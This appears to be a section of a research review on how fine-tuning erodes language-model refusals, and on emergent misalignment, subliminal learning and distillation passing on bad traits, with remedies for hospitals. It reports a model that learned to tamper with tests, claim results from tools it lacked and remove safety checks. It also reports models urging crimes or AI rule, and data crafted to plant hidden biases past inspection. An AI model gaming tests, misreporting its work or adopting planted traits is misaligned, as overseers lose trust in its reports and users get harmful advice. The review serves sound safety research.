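Training all the parameters did so much general damage that a developer would probably notice. Llama's MMLU score ended close to the 25% expected from guessing. The result for Llama with LoRA is more worrying, because the model kept nearly all its knowledge and still complied with almost half of the harmful requests. A developer who tested only its knowledge would have no reason to suspect that its safety training had weakened.

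Some researchers attribute the loss of safety to a few unusual examples that push the model's parameters in the opposite direction to its safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety. The model then complied with 52.7% to 66.7% of harmful requests, depending on how they measured conflict, compared with 76.2% after fine-tuning on random examples. Removing the worst examples therefore reduces the problem but leaves most of it.

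Their explanation is that the model still recognises a harmful request but no longer refuses it. They translated the model's internal state after each layer into words to see whether a refusal or a helpful opening was more likely. In the safety-trained model, refusal took the lead in the late layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the refusal signal still rose, but the signal for helping rose earlier and higher. Copying the final layer's state from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the lead that refusal had lost. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the final layer's state largely determines the next word, whatever happened in earlier layers.

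In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared layer 13 of Llama 2 with the same layer in a medical version of the model. The signal for refusal was about a quarter weaker in the medical model. Almost none of that loss came from the layer's own parameters, so it must have started in earlier layers.

Both studies suggest that fine-tuning weakens refusal without erasing it, and that refusal is easy to restore. When Guo and colleagues made one affected model start its replies with an apology, its compliance with harmful requests fell from 59.6% to 2.1% without any retraining.

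### Three small models in three fields

Unlike Alpaca, the data in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) is specialised. It consists of medical exam questions and research abstracts, legal cases and contracts, and financial questions and news. Paramkusham used a form of LoRA to train three models of 1 to 2.6 billion parameters on either ordinary data or a version with misleading statements added. Repeating this with four training methods and three random starting points gave 216 runs.

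He measured safety by counting how many of 200 harmful requests a model did not refuse, and truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. These are the results for ordinary data without any safety measures, with truthfulness on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model and measure | Before | Healthcare | Law | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, not refused | 1.5% | 11.8% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
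| Llama 3.2 1B, not refused | 8.5% | 13.3% | 10.2% | 11.2% |
| TinyLlama 1B, not refused | 100% | 97.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Gemma-2 2B, truthfulness | 0.531 | 0.462 | 0.523 | 0.475 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, truthfulness | 0.434 | 0.408 | 0.456 | 0.456 |
| TinyLlama 1B, truthfulness | 0.374 | 0.367 | 0.370 | 0.355 |

TinyLlama never refused even before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning could not reduce its refusals. In the two safety-trained models, the rate rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, by an average of 3.3 percentage points across both kinds of data. Gemma's truthfulness score fell by 10–13% after training on healthcare or finance data, while Llama's rose slightly after training on law or finance data. The misleading statements made no consistent difference.

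This is far milder than the collapse that Guo and colleagues found. LoRA probably explains much of the difference, since it also prevented the collapse at 100 examples in their tests. The data may matter too, because most of Paramkusham's medical examples ask the model to pick an option or say yes, no or maybe, whereas Alpaca trains it to follow whatever instruction it receives. A hospital's chat data would be more like Alpaca.

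Paramkusham tried three safety measures, with disappointing results. The first added DPO on 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a general preference set from Anthropic. It had almost no effect, but the loss stayed at about 0.69 throughout, the value for a 50/50 guess. The model had learned nothing from the pairs, so the result is little evidence of whether DPO can preserve safety.

The second measure, safety replay, mixed preferred answers from HH-RLHF into the field's training data. This raised the share of harmful requests that models failed to refuse by another 9.6 points on average, and by 44.7 points for Gemma in healthcare. Results also varied widely between runs. Three runs of Gemma on finance that differed only in their random starting point failed to refuse 2.0%, 15.0% and 69.5% of requests.

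In law and finance, replay also used over four times as much field data as ordinary training, which could explain some of the harm. In healthcare, both used the same amount, so the safety examples are the more likely cause. Most preferred answers in HH-RLHF are helpful replies, and few are refusals. When Paramkusham trained Gemma on these answers alone, the share of prompts it didn't refuse rose from 1.5% to 24.5%.

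The third measure was to train a separate set of added parameters on HH-RLHF and merge it with the specialised set. This left refusals almost unchanged but lowered Gemma's truthfulness by a further 0.04.

An earlier version of the paper reported that Llama failed to refuse 70.2% of harmful requests after legal training. The corrected figure is 10.2%. Paramkusham's program looked for phrases such as "I can't" typed with a straight apostrophe, so it missed refusals in which Llama used a curly one. The corrected count still treats any reply without a listed phrase as a failure, even if the reply is useless to a criminal. The study also has a single author, no tests of statistical significance, and models much smaller than most hospitals would choose, so its averages are a rough guide at best.

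### Medical models in charge of a robot

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) compared 14 published medical models with their general counterparts. Each model controlled a simulated robot in a patient's room and received 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving one patient another's medication. GPT-5.4 judged whether each model's replies and planned actions broke the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

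The medical models broke them 3.4 points less often on average, but only 7 of the 14 improved and the difference could easily be chance. The UltraMedical models were safer than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. Google's MedGemma was less safe than its counterpart at 4 billion parameters and safer at 27 billion.

UltraMedical used repeated preference training as well as SFT, which might explain its better result, but the models also differed in other ways that the comparison can't rule out. General models often failed the test too. The average violation rate was 54.4% across all 72 models and 80.7% for the Llama family, which many of the medical models came from. At that rate, a model already obeys about four in five harmful instructions, so fine-tuning can't weaken its safety much further.

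### Refusing crime and giving safe advice

A model that refuses every request for a poison can still give answer B to the patient on warfarin, because the patient's question is innocent and gives the model no reason to refuse. General safety tests rarely check for this kind of unsafe professional advice.

MedSafetyBench (Han and colleagues, 2024) comes closer. Its unsafe requests are based on the AMA's nine principles, and *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes them as reflecting a clinician's point of view. The newer PatientSafetyBench focuses on risks to patients, including harmful advice, overconfident diagnosis and misinformation.

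Chhabra and colleagues tested five specialised models on 100 general harmful requests and on harmful requests from each model's own field. Their results suggest that general and professional safety can be quite different.

| Specialised model | Complied with general requests | Complied with requests from its field |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 0% | 28.8% |
| Llama 2, law | 0% | 17.0% |
| Llama 2, finance | 0% | 8.5% |
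| Gemma 2, medicine | 1% | 20.0% |
| Gemma 2, finance | 21% | 71.8% |

A developer who used only the general requests would have approved at least four of these models. But the rates describe the models after specialisation, so they don't show how much of the gap fine-tuning caused. The requests may also differ in difficulty.

The medical requests came from MedSafetyBench, but law and finance had few standard tests, so the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft requests and kept 201 for law and 142 for finance. Specialised safety data is also scarce for training. A developer with no expert labels for ordinary answers is unlikely to have expert examples of when a financial adviser should decline or how a pharmacist should give a warning. General safety data is easy to find, but a model may learn little about these cases from it, and training on HH-RLHF made Gemma worse even at general refusals.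 Written policies can supply some of the missing examples, as *PolicyAlign* showed.

The field's own data may also be unsafe. Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol score the safety of HealthCareMagic-100k, 100,000 medical questions and answers that developers have used for fine-tuning. It rated only 27.7% of the answers safe. A language model may be stricter than a clinician about missing caveats, but a model trained on this data would learn to make the same omissions. Training on wrong answers can also affect a model's behaviour on other subjects, which the next section covers.

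### Mixing in safety examples

The most direct remedy is to include safe behaviour in the training data. Shi and colleagues began with 25,000 HealthCareMagic answers that GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten for safety and clinicians had reviewed. They then searched another 25,000 examples, which clinicians had not reviewed, for more safe ones.

1. The method trains a model on the reviewed answers and the pool together, giving each example in the pool a weight.
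2. It raises the weights of examples that this model finds easy to predict. An example that clashes with the reviewed answers tends to stay hard to predict, so it loses weight.
3. A penalty stops a few examples from taking most of the weight, which would make the ranking of the rest unreliable.
4. The developer keeps the highest-weighted examples and adds them to the reviewed set.
5. A fresh copy of the original model trains on this safety set and on 50,000 ordinary medical examples.

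The final step minimises

ρ × (average loss on the safety set) + (1 − ρ) × (average loss on the ordinary set)

where ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much safety counts. Raising it trades some medical ability for safety.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of safe answers on PatientSafetyBench was 4.6 points higher than with the next best selection method, and for Qwen3-8B it was 3.0 points higher. Scores on HealthBench remained competitive. An LLM judge graded the safety answers, but its verdicts matched clinicians' on 88.8% of a sample.

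It is less clear that the method selected answers because they were safe. GPT-5.6 Sol had also rewritten 20,000 of the 25,000 answers in the pool, using the same instructions, and the other 5,000 were high-risk originals. A method that selected answers resembling GPT's writing would work well on this pool but might fail on a hospital's own records. The method is also expensive. If one physician spent six minutes on each of the 25,000 reviewed answers, at the earlier rate of $140 an hour, the review alone would cost $350,000.

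*Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) describes a method that needs only a few dozen trusted examples from the target task and a public collection of harmful ones. The method gives more weight to training examples that resemble the trusted set and less to those that resemble the harmful set. It measures resemblance using the model's internal representations. The paper tests the method on general instructions, news and mathematics.

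### Limiting how far the model moves

Many developers already use LoRA to save computing power, and it also helps protect a model's safety training. In tests by Guo and colleagues, it worked well with 100 examples, but with 5,000 it protected Qwen much better than Llama. They also tried a training method that favours parameter settings where small changes have little effect, but Llama still complied with 63.3% of harmful requests after 100 examples.

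Extra safety training before fine-tuning didn't protect the model much either. Guo and colleagues trained Llama on about 10,000 examples of refusals, which reduced its compliance with harmful requests to zero. Fine-tuning all its parameters on 100 harmless examples then raised compliance to 59.6%.

### Restoring refusals after training

A developer can also repair the finished model, which may be the only option for a hospital that downloads one. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes organisations that have to deploy, block or patch such a model without a full record of how its supplier trained it.

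Guo and colleagues found that 10 safety examples brought compliance with harmful requests back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and that 50 were enough after training on 5,000. A hospital could easily write 50 refusals. The repair usually reduced general ability only slightly, though in one case the score on a reading test fell by 10.6 points. A developer should check that the repaired model still answers ordinary questions.

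Chhabra and colleagues avoid retraining altogether. Their method, SPECTRA, takes the original safety-trained model's average internal state on harmful requests and subtracts its average on harmless ones. The difference, r, is a direction associated with refusal. SPECTRA then edits the parameters of one layer in the specialised model, so that its output h becomes

h + β r, with β = α (r · Πh)

The developer chooses the strength α, and Πh is the part of the output that resembles what the layer produces for harmful requests. The dot product measures how far that part already points towards refusal. For a harmless request, β should be near zero, so the edit has little effect.

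SPECTRA cut compliance with harmful medical requests from 28.8% to 11.6% for Llama 2, and with harmful financial requests from 71.8% to 7.0% for Gemma 2. The financial Llama's compliance fell from 8.5% to 7.0%, a difference of two requests out of 142. Wrongful refusals of harmless requests rose by at most 1.3 points. The financial Gemma improved most but lost 5 points on a reading test. SPECTRA requires the original model and some tuning for each new model, but no safety data from the field. It strengthens only refusal, so it can't correct bad advice.

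Merging a specialist with a safety-trained assistant, described earlier, is another repair that needs no further training.

### Steering the model as it answers

The simplest method is to prompt the model with a reminder to be responsible. Nakao and Takemoto tried this on the 17 models with the highest violation rates, and the average rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. With the reminder, the small MedGemma model refused 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7.0%, which would make it useless as an assistant.

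Other methods let a safer general model influence the specialist's choice of words. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) found that this can interfere with the specialist's work. When Qwen3-8B guided a mathematical model, the share of its answers marked correct fell from 79.0% to 27.7%. In most of the failures, the model had reached the right answer but kept writing, and the marking program marked a later number instead.

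Their alternative, CREST, changes the specialist's internal state rather than its word probabilities. After the specialist writes the first few tokens of its answer, CREST compares the specialist's internal state with its states on safe and unsafe examples. If the answer looks unsafe, CREST shifts the specialist's internal state in a direction taken from the general model for the next 50 tokens, then lets the specialist continue alone.

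| Model and measure | Without CREST | With CREST |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, insecure code | 18% | 14% |
| Mathematics, safe responses | 92% | 96% |
| Medicine, unsafe requests refused | 99% | 99% |

CREST barely changed the models' ability in their own fields, but answers took about 1.3 times as long. It also requires 100 example prompts for each field and a second model running alongside the first. The medical test left almost no room for improvement, so it shows only that CREST didn't make a cautious model worse.

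## Can synthetic data change behaviour that it does not mention?

If a hospital trains a model on bad answers about drugs, the model is likely to give bad advice about drugs, and it may also start giving reckless financial advice or suggesting crimes. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of flawed examples. A pharmacist could spot the errors in this hospital's examples by reading them.

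In subliminal learning, a model can also acquire a trait from examples that contain nothing wrong, such as lists of numbers that another model wrote. A pharmacist who read every example would find nothing to remove. The two effects have different causes and require different precautions.

### From insecure code to bad medical advice

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model trained only on such code can come to endorse extremist politics and rule by AI.

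Turner and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports advice. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a financial dataset of this kind, with 6,000 questions and answers that recommend putting emergency savings into volatile assets or borrowing to speculate. Turner and colleagues found that a 14-billion-parameter model could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of its answers remained coherent. Coherence matters because a model that produces gibberish is easy to notice.

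The most detailed experiments on professional advice are in OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025). The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one for each question. The obviously wrong answers were often absurd, such as telling someone never to see a doctor, while the subtly wrong ones contained more technical detail.

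The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers. They asked each copy 44 questions, most of them unrelated to its training, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, and none of the correct sets did. The correct sets covered the same subjects and involved the same amount of training, so the errors must have caused the change. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. When a copy trained on bad car-maintenance advice was asked for ways to make money quickly, its first three suggestions were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

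This problem differs from the loss of refusals after training on correct data. When the researchers repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o without safety training, that version became about as misaligned as the ordinary one.

Reinforcement learning can also cause misalignment. Wang and colleagues used it to train o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers about health, law, cars or programming. The model received only scores, with no example answers, and still became misaligned in many of the tests. An LLM judge that consistently favours dangerous prescriptions could therefore cause misalignment beyond bad prescribing, though this grader was instructed to reward errors and a real judge would reward them by accident.

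Learning to cheat had a narrower effect. A version of o3-mini that learned to pass programming tests by tampering with them gave no misaligned answers to the 44 questions, but it was more likely to claim results from tools it didn't have and to remove safety checks that got in the way of a task. These changes are a reason to worry about models that learn to exploit a rubric.

### How many wrong answers does it take?

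Wang and colleagues mixed correct and wrong answers in different proportions, always using 6,000 in total. With subtly wrong health advice, misalignment appeared once 25% of the answers were wrong. With insecure code, it appeared only at 75% and was mild. They warn that 25% is not a safe limit, because other work has altered models' behaviour with much smaller amounts of poisoned data.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, ran a similar experiment in finance, health, law and programming. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 answers, of which 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% were correct, and repeated each run three times. Their charts show clear misalignment only when more than three quarters of the answers were wrong. Subtle errors did more harm than obvious ones in finance and law, but not in health.

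The paper is hard to rely on because it contradicts itself. Its results section calls the effect of 10–25% wrong data insignificant, while its discussion claims that the same amount increased dangerous and misaligned answers tenfold. Its baseline is also the original GPT-4o rather than a model fine-tuned entirely on correct answers, so the comparison doesn't separate the harm of wrong answers from the harm of fine-tuning itself. Two of the three authors work for Invisible Technologies, a data-services company that has an interest in strict standards for training data.

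The threshold probably depends on the subject and the kind of error. In the earlier example, 2,000 of the 20,000 answers are wrong. That 10% error rate is below the level at which OpenAI's researchers measured misaligned answers, but they found a warning sign inside the model at 5%.

### A bad character from pretraining

Wang and colleagues found the warning sign with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into many features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of text. They searched 2.1 million features of GPT-4o for those that became more active after training on wrong answers. They then increased or reduced the strongest candidates to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

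The most influential feature responds in ordinary text to the speech of morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Increasing it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and reducing it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several other influential features respond to sarcasm or to terrible advice given as a joke.

During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker, including malicious ones. These results suggest that fine-tuning on harmful answers strengthens a malicious character because doing so makes those answers more probable, and that this character makes harmful answers more probable in every other subject too. One reasoning model, rewarded for insecure code, mentioned a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning.

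A simplified calculation shows why the share of harmful answers would matter. Suppose the training answers all come from one of two advisers: an honest one who gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, or a malicious one who does so 50% of the time. Each harmful answer multiplies the odds that the adviser is malicious by 50 (0.50/0.01), and each sound answer roughly halves them (0.50/0.99). The odds therefore tend to rise if more than about 15% of the answers are harmful, and to fall if fewer are. With one harmful answer in four, they rise about sixfold every four answers, while with one in ten, they fall by almost 90% every ten answers.

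If the honest adviser made harmful mistakes 10% of the time, the balance point would rise to about 27%, because a mistake would be weaker evidence of which character made it. These numbers are invented, and a real model can blend characters instead of adopting one. But the calculation fits two of the findings, that misalignment appears above some share of wrong answers and that correct answers can reverse it.

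### Advice spreads to advice

Testing a model only in the field of its training data can miss much of the damage. Askin and colleagues wrote good and bad answers for every combination of three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticising and summarising). They fine-tuned a model on 4,100 bad answers from one combination, then tested it on all twelve. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it was also coherent.

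Misalignment spread more easily between subjects than between tasks, so a model trained on bad medical advice was more likely to give bad financial advice than to write bad medical summaries. The task also affected the overall amount of misalignment. The table gives the average rate of misaligned answers across all twelve combinations.

| Task in the bad training data | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B |
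|---|---|---|
| Giving advice | 59.6% | 52.3% |
| Tutoring | 69.4% | 62.7% |
| Criticising | 56.7% | 46.7% |
| Summarising | 22.7% | 24.2% |

Misalignment also spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both let a model tell someone directly what to do. Open-ended questions produced more misaligned answers than narrow ones, which leave less room for an answer that is harmful and still makes sense. A hospital assistant that answers patients' questions is close to the worst case, because it gives direct advice and takes open-ended questions. An assistant that summarises records has less scope to do harm.

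### How easily does correct data reverse the effect?

A small amount of fine-tuning can reverse emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 training steps with four examples each, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning it instead on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with programming, reduced the share to 0.5%.

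Askin and colleagues found much the same with open models. Correct answers from almost any of their twelve combinations brought misalignment close to zero, whatever had caused it.

But correct answers from another subject don't necessarily repair the original fault. The model that OpenAI retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours hadn't fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps. A hospital could probably use a few hundred sound answers on any subject to stop a model from suggesting crimes, but it would still need a pharmacist to correct what the model had learned about warfarin.

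### Are honest mistakes as dangerous?

The bad datasets in these experiments are artificial because a model wrote them under instructions to be wrong. Their errors are therefore consistent, and the student may be learning the intention behind them. A teacher that tries to write good answers makes less consistent mistakes, normally among a larger number of correct answers.

The available evidence suggests that honest mistakes are less dangerous. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on several sets of human work, including poor solutions to mathematics problems and real code with security flaws. Misaligned answers appeared only when the model was also becoming incoherent. Among models that remained coherent, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned. Training on the faulty sets gave only slightly worse results than training on the sound ones, so something other than the errors seems to have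 caused most of the effect. In Paramkusham's experiments, misleading statements made no consistent difference.

These tests don't show whether synthetic data can have this effect in medicine, law or finance. Training on wrong steps in mathematics solutions is unlikely to strengthen a malicious character in the model, because those errors hurt nobody, but training on wrong doses might. The human datasets also didn't contain the kind of mistakes a synthetic pipeline produces, which come from a model meant to answer correctly.

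Some real datasets may also have far more than 25% bad answers, judging by GPT-5.6 Sol's ratings of HealthCareMagic. Many of those answers may only lack a warning, which is a weaker sign of malice than a dangerous instruction. No experiment here shows whether thousands of such omissions would make a model give reckless advice about money as well as medicine.

### How numbers can carry a love of owls

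In subliminal learning, the data would pass any check for errors. The main study is *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026). *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes the design of that study and repeats part of it.

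1. The researchers give a teacher model a trait, either by fine-tuning it or by adding a system prompt, a standing instruction that a model reads before the user's message. The prompt might say that the teacher loves owls and thinks about them all the time.
2. The teacher writes data on something unrelated, such as continuations of a list of numbers. In other versions it writes code or step-by-step reasoning.
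3. A filter removes anything that refers to the trait. For numbers, it keeps only correctly formatted lists.
4. A student that starts from the same base model trains on the remaining data, without seeing the teacher's instruction.
5. A second student trains on data from an ordinary copy of the model with no special trait. This is the control.
6. The researchers ask both students neutral questions, such as what their favourite animal is.

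The student of the owl-loving teacher named owls more often than the control did. According to Nature Asia's *人工知能:LLMの特性はデータに含まれる隠れたシグナルをつうじてほかのモデルに漏れ出すかもしれない* (2026), a Japanese summary of the study, students trained on number sequences from a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) have since measured the effect in open models in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on number sequences from a copy of itself, and the share of answers that named owls rose from 1.1% to 30.7%. With a malicious teacher model, the share of misaligned answers rose from zero to 29.5%. The results for animals varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points for owls.

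### The effect does not always appear

van der Weijden and colleagues couldn't repeat the original's main experiments, which used GPT-4.1, because OpenAI no longer offers fine-tuning for that family. They tested three open models instead: Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-4B and Ministral-8B. Each teacher wrote 30,000 number sequences, of which the student trained on 10,000.

Qwen acquired several animal preferences, as in the original study, and some much stronger political ones. After training on numbers from a teacher that admired Donald Trump, Qwen named him in 78% of its answers about its favourite politician, compared with 0.06% for the control. It also became less likely to refuse to name a politician, which suggests that a hidden preference can weaken a model's caution as well as change its opinions.

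But Gemma showed a smaller effect and Ministral almost none. Qwen also became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favoured them. The effect was generally weaker when the teachers wrote chess moves instead of numbers. Single-digit numbers transmitted more than three-digit ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, because single-digit numbers leave less room for a hidden signal.

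*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the effect depends on how the developer trains the student. LoRA's rank setting controls how many parameters it adds. A preference for cats passed to Qwen most strongly at rank 8, and a preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect weakened at very low and very high ranks, and disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters.

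The system prompt mattered just as much. Qwen normally named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training with its usual system prompt on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it named them in up to 50.4% of answers when tested with the same prompt. Without a system prompt, the figure never exceeded 13.1%. When the researchers switched off the added parameters only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, most of the effect disappeared.

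Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is fragile and unreliable. This would reassure a developer who trains all of a model's parameters, though such training did far more damage to refusals in the experiments described earlier. A hospital is more likely to use LoRA to save money and to keep the same system prompt from training to deployment, and the effect was strongest under those conditions.

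It is also too early to attribute the effect purely to LoRA. The original study found it in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose the training method. Results for Llama 3.1 conflict. Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in it, whereas Liu and colleagues found that it acquired a preference for owls in some runs but hardly any other trait.

### Why a shared base model matters

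An instruction to love owls slightly changes which numbers a model writes. Liu and colleagues measure this change for each response r with a preference gap:

gap(r) = log P(r | trait instruction) − average of log P(r | neutral instruction)

P is the probability that a model gives to the response, and the average covers several neutral instructions. Some responses have a negative gap, but the average gap over everything the teacher writes under the trait instruction can't be negative. It equals a KL divergence, like the average penalty in on-policy distillation, and is zero only if the instruction changes nothing.

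Suppose loving owls raises the chance that the next number is 7 from 10% to 12%, and leaves the other numbers in the same proportions. The average gap is then about 0.002 per number, which is far too small to notice in one list but adds up to about 210 across 10,000 lists of ten numbers. Tests on real data are consistent with a weak signal spread over many examples. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish a trait-bearing teacher's lists from control lists, and it scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.5.

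Training makes the student more likely to produce the teacher's lists. If the student starts with the same parameters as the teacher, the adjustments that favour those numbers partly overlap with those that favour owls, because the owl instruction produced both preferences in the same network. The student therefore moves towards the state that the instruction would have put it in. In a model with different parameters, a slight preference for 7 may have no connection with owls.

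Liu and colleagues tested this by measuring how far students moved in the direction of the trait. The gap of a single example correlated only weakly with the effect of one training step (0.05 to 0.27). After 200 steps, students trained on data with larger average gaps had usually moved further, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.85. These higher correlations are based on only ten students per setting, but they support the idea that many tiny effects add up.

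The researchers then tried every pairing of Qwen, Llama and Gemma as teacher and student. To make the trait more likely to pass on, they trained each student on the quarter of the teacher's lists with the largest gaps, as measured on the student. Owls made up 7% to 29% of the student's answers when teacher and student were the same model, compared with 0.8% to 2.1% for mixed pairs. With a malicious Qwen teacher, the Qwen student gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, while the Llama and Gemma students each did so less than 0.5% of the time.

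Using a teacher from a different model family does not guarantee protection, though. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which unsafe behaviour passed between families through filtered records of AI agents' work. Such records contain decisions and actions, which can reveal much more about a teacher than numbers do.

### Keeping the student from drifting

Liu and colleagues use their measure of drift as a control. Before training, they choose a narrow range around the student's starting point, which they call a corridor. Training then minimises

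ordinary SFT loss + λ × (distance outside the corridor)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Inside the corridor the penalty is zero and training proceeds as usual. The table shows how often a trait appeared with and without it.

| Student and trait | Before training | Ordinary SFT | With the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, misaligned answers | 0.0% | 29.5% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, owls | 1.1% | 30.7% | 1.7% |
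| Qwen, whales | 0.6% | 48.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen, dogs | 10.3% | 28.9% | 13.6% |
| Llama, owls | 1.0% | 17.8% | 0.6% |
| Llama, misaligned answers | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

The control hardly reduced Qwen's accuracy on the number task, but it lowered Llama's by about 4 points when the traits were animal preferences. A general penalty for moving away from the original model reduced accuracy more, by roughly 12 points in Qwen when it suppressed misaligned answers equally well.

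The main weakness is that the developer has to name the trait in advance. A hospital could set up a corridor for malicious behaviour, but not for a preference it had never suspected, such as favouring one manufacturer's drugs. The researchers also leave open whether longer training would let a trait develop outside the direction they measured.

### On-policy distillation passes on more than fine-tuning does

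The original study used numbers and animals, which are very different from a hospital's training data. Nature Asia reports that the study's researchers consider its traits simplistic. Askin and colleagues instead used ordinary questions and answers and compared three ways of training a student model.

The teachers had already become misaligned through training on bad answers, as in the emergent misalignment experiments above. Each student started from the same safety-trained model as its teacher. The training set had 240 harmless questions on a wide range of subjects, with up to five answers each.

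- In SFT, the student imitated the teacher's answers after Gemini-2.5-Flash had filtered out any that looked misaligned or incoherent.
- In off-policy distillation, the student read the same filtered answers but learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, including the ones the teacher didn't choose.
- In on-policy distillation, the student wrote its own answers and the teacher scored each token, as described earlier.

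The table gives the average rate of misaligned answers afterwards.

| Model and training | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The misaligned teacher | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Student, SFT | 29.8% | 26.3% |
| Student, off-policy distillation | 39.9% | 36.0% |
| Student, on-policy distillation | 41.2% | 36.5% |

On-policy distillation passed on more misalignment than SFT, even though the student was never trained on text written by the teacher. Removing the student's own misaligned attempts before each update left it just as misaligned, although the filter discarded 15–20% of them.

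This is easier to explain than the owl experiments. When a misaligned teacher scores an answer about savings, it can favour slightly more reckless wording at every token. Those scores directly teach the student to prefer such wording, even if no finished answer looks harmful. The SFT data may also have contained mildly bad advice, because the filter accepted answers with alignment scores as low as about 60 out of 100.

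Mathematics problems are a stricter test because they leave little room for bad advice. Replacing the general questions with mathematics problems made the effect much weaker but didn't eliminate it. In a test on medicine and sport, Llama's rate of misaligned answers was 6.7% before training. It rose to 57.6% after SFT on general questions and 25.6% after SFT on mathematics. With on-policy distillation, the rates were 67.2% for general questions and 24.5% for mathematics. Training the student only to match the teacher's probabilities on the reference solutions supplied with the problems still raised the rate to 21.8%.

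The researchers also had one misaligned teacher supply the probabilities while a different misaligned model wrote the answers. The student's pattern of bad behaviour closely followed the teacher's. With a Qwen teacher trained on bad medical tutoring, the student's average rate of bad behaviour was about 52%, whichever model had written the text. With a teacher trained on bad sports summaries, the rate was between 13% and 16%. Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines which bad behaviours a student acquires, while the data determine how strongly it acquires them.

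The same process can also help developers. When the researchers gave misaligned students a well-behaved teacher, all three training methods restored their alignment almost to its original level. Thinking Machines Lab repaired its internal assistant in a similar way.

### Choosing a teacher and relying on filters

Filtering is still worthwhile against emergent misalignment, because the harm comes from answers that a reader can recognise as wrong. Even an imperfect filter can help. If 30% of a teacher's health answers are wrong and the filter removes two thirds of them, the error rate in the remaining data falls to 12.5%, below the level at which OpenAI's researchers measured misaligned answers. Wang and colleagues advise developers to check most carefully the data that a model sees near the end of training. A hospital with few pharmacist hours could use them to check that data.

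Filtering protects much less against subliminal learning, since every individual example may be acceptable. Rewording the data isn't a reliable remedy either. Liu and colleagues cite research in which traits passed between copies of the same model through reworded text. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) showed that deliberately tampered synthetic data can pass inspection and still plant a chosen social bias in a model.

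The choice of teacher therefore matters more than how clean its answers are. Before using a specialised model that scores well on medical exams as a teacher, a hospital should check how that model gives advice about money, law and personal problems. Bad behaviour there would be a reason to reject the teacher even if all its medical answers were correct. This applies most strongly to on-policy distillation, where there may be no teacher-written text to inspect.

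For SFT answers, using a teacher from a different model family than the student reduces the risk of passing on hidden traits. For example, GPT-4o wrote Hitachi's car-repair examples for a much smaller model, so its quirks would have been less likely to reach the student than if both had started as the same model. GPT-4o could still pass on visible mistakes, which a mechanic would have to find.

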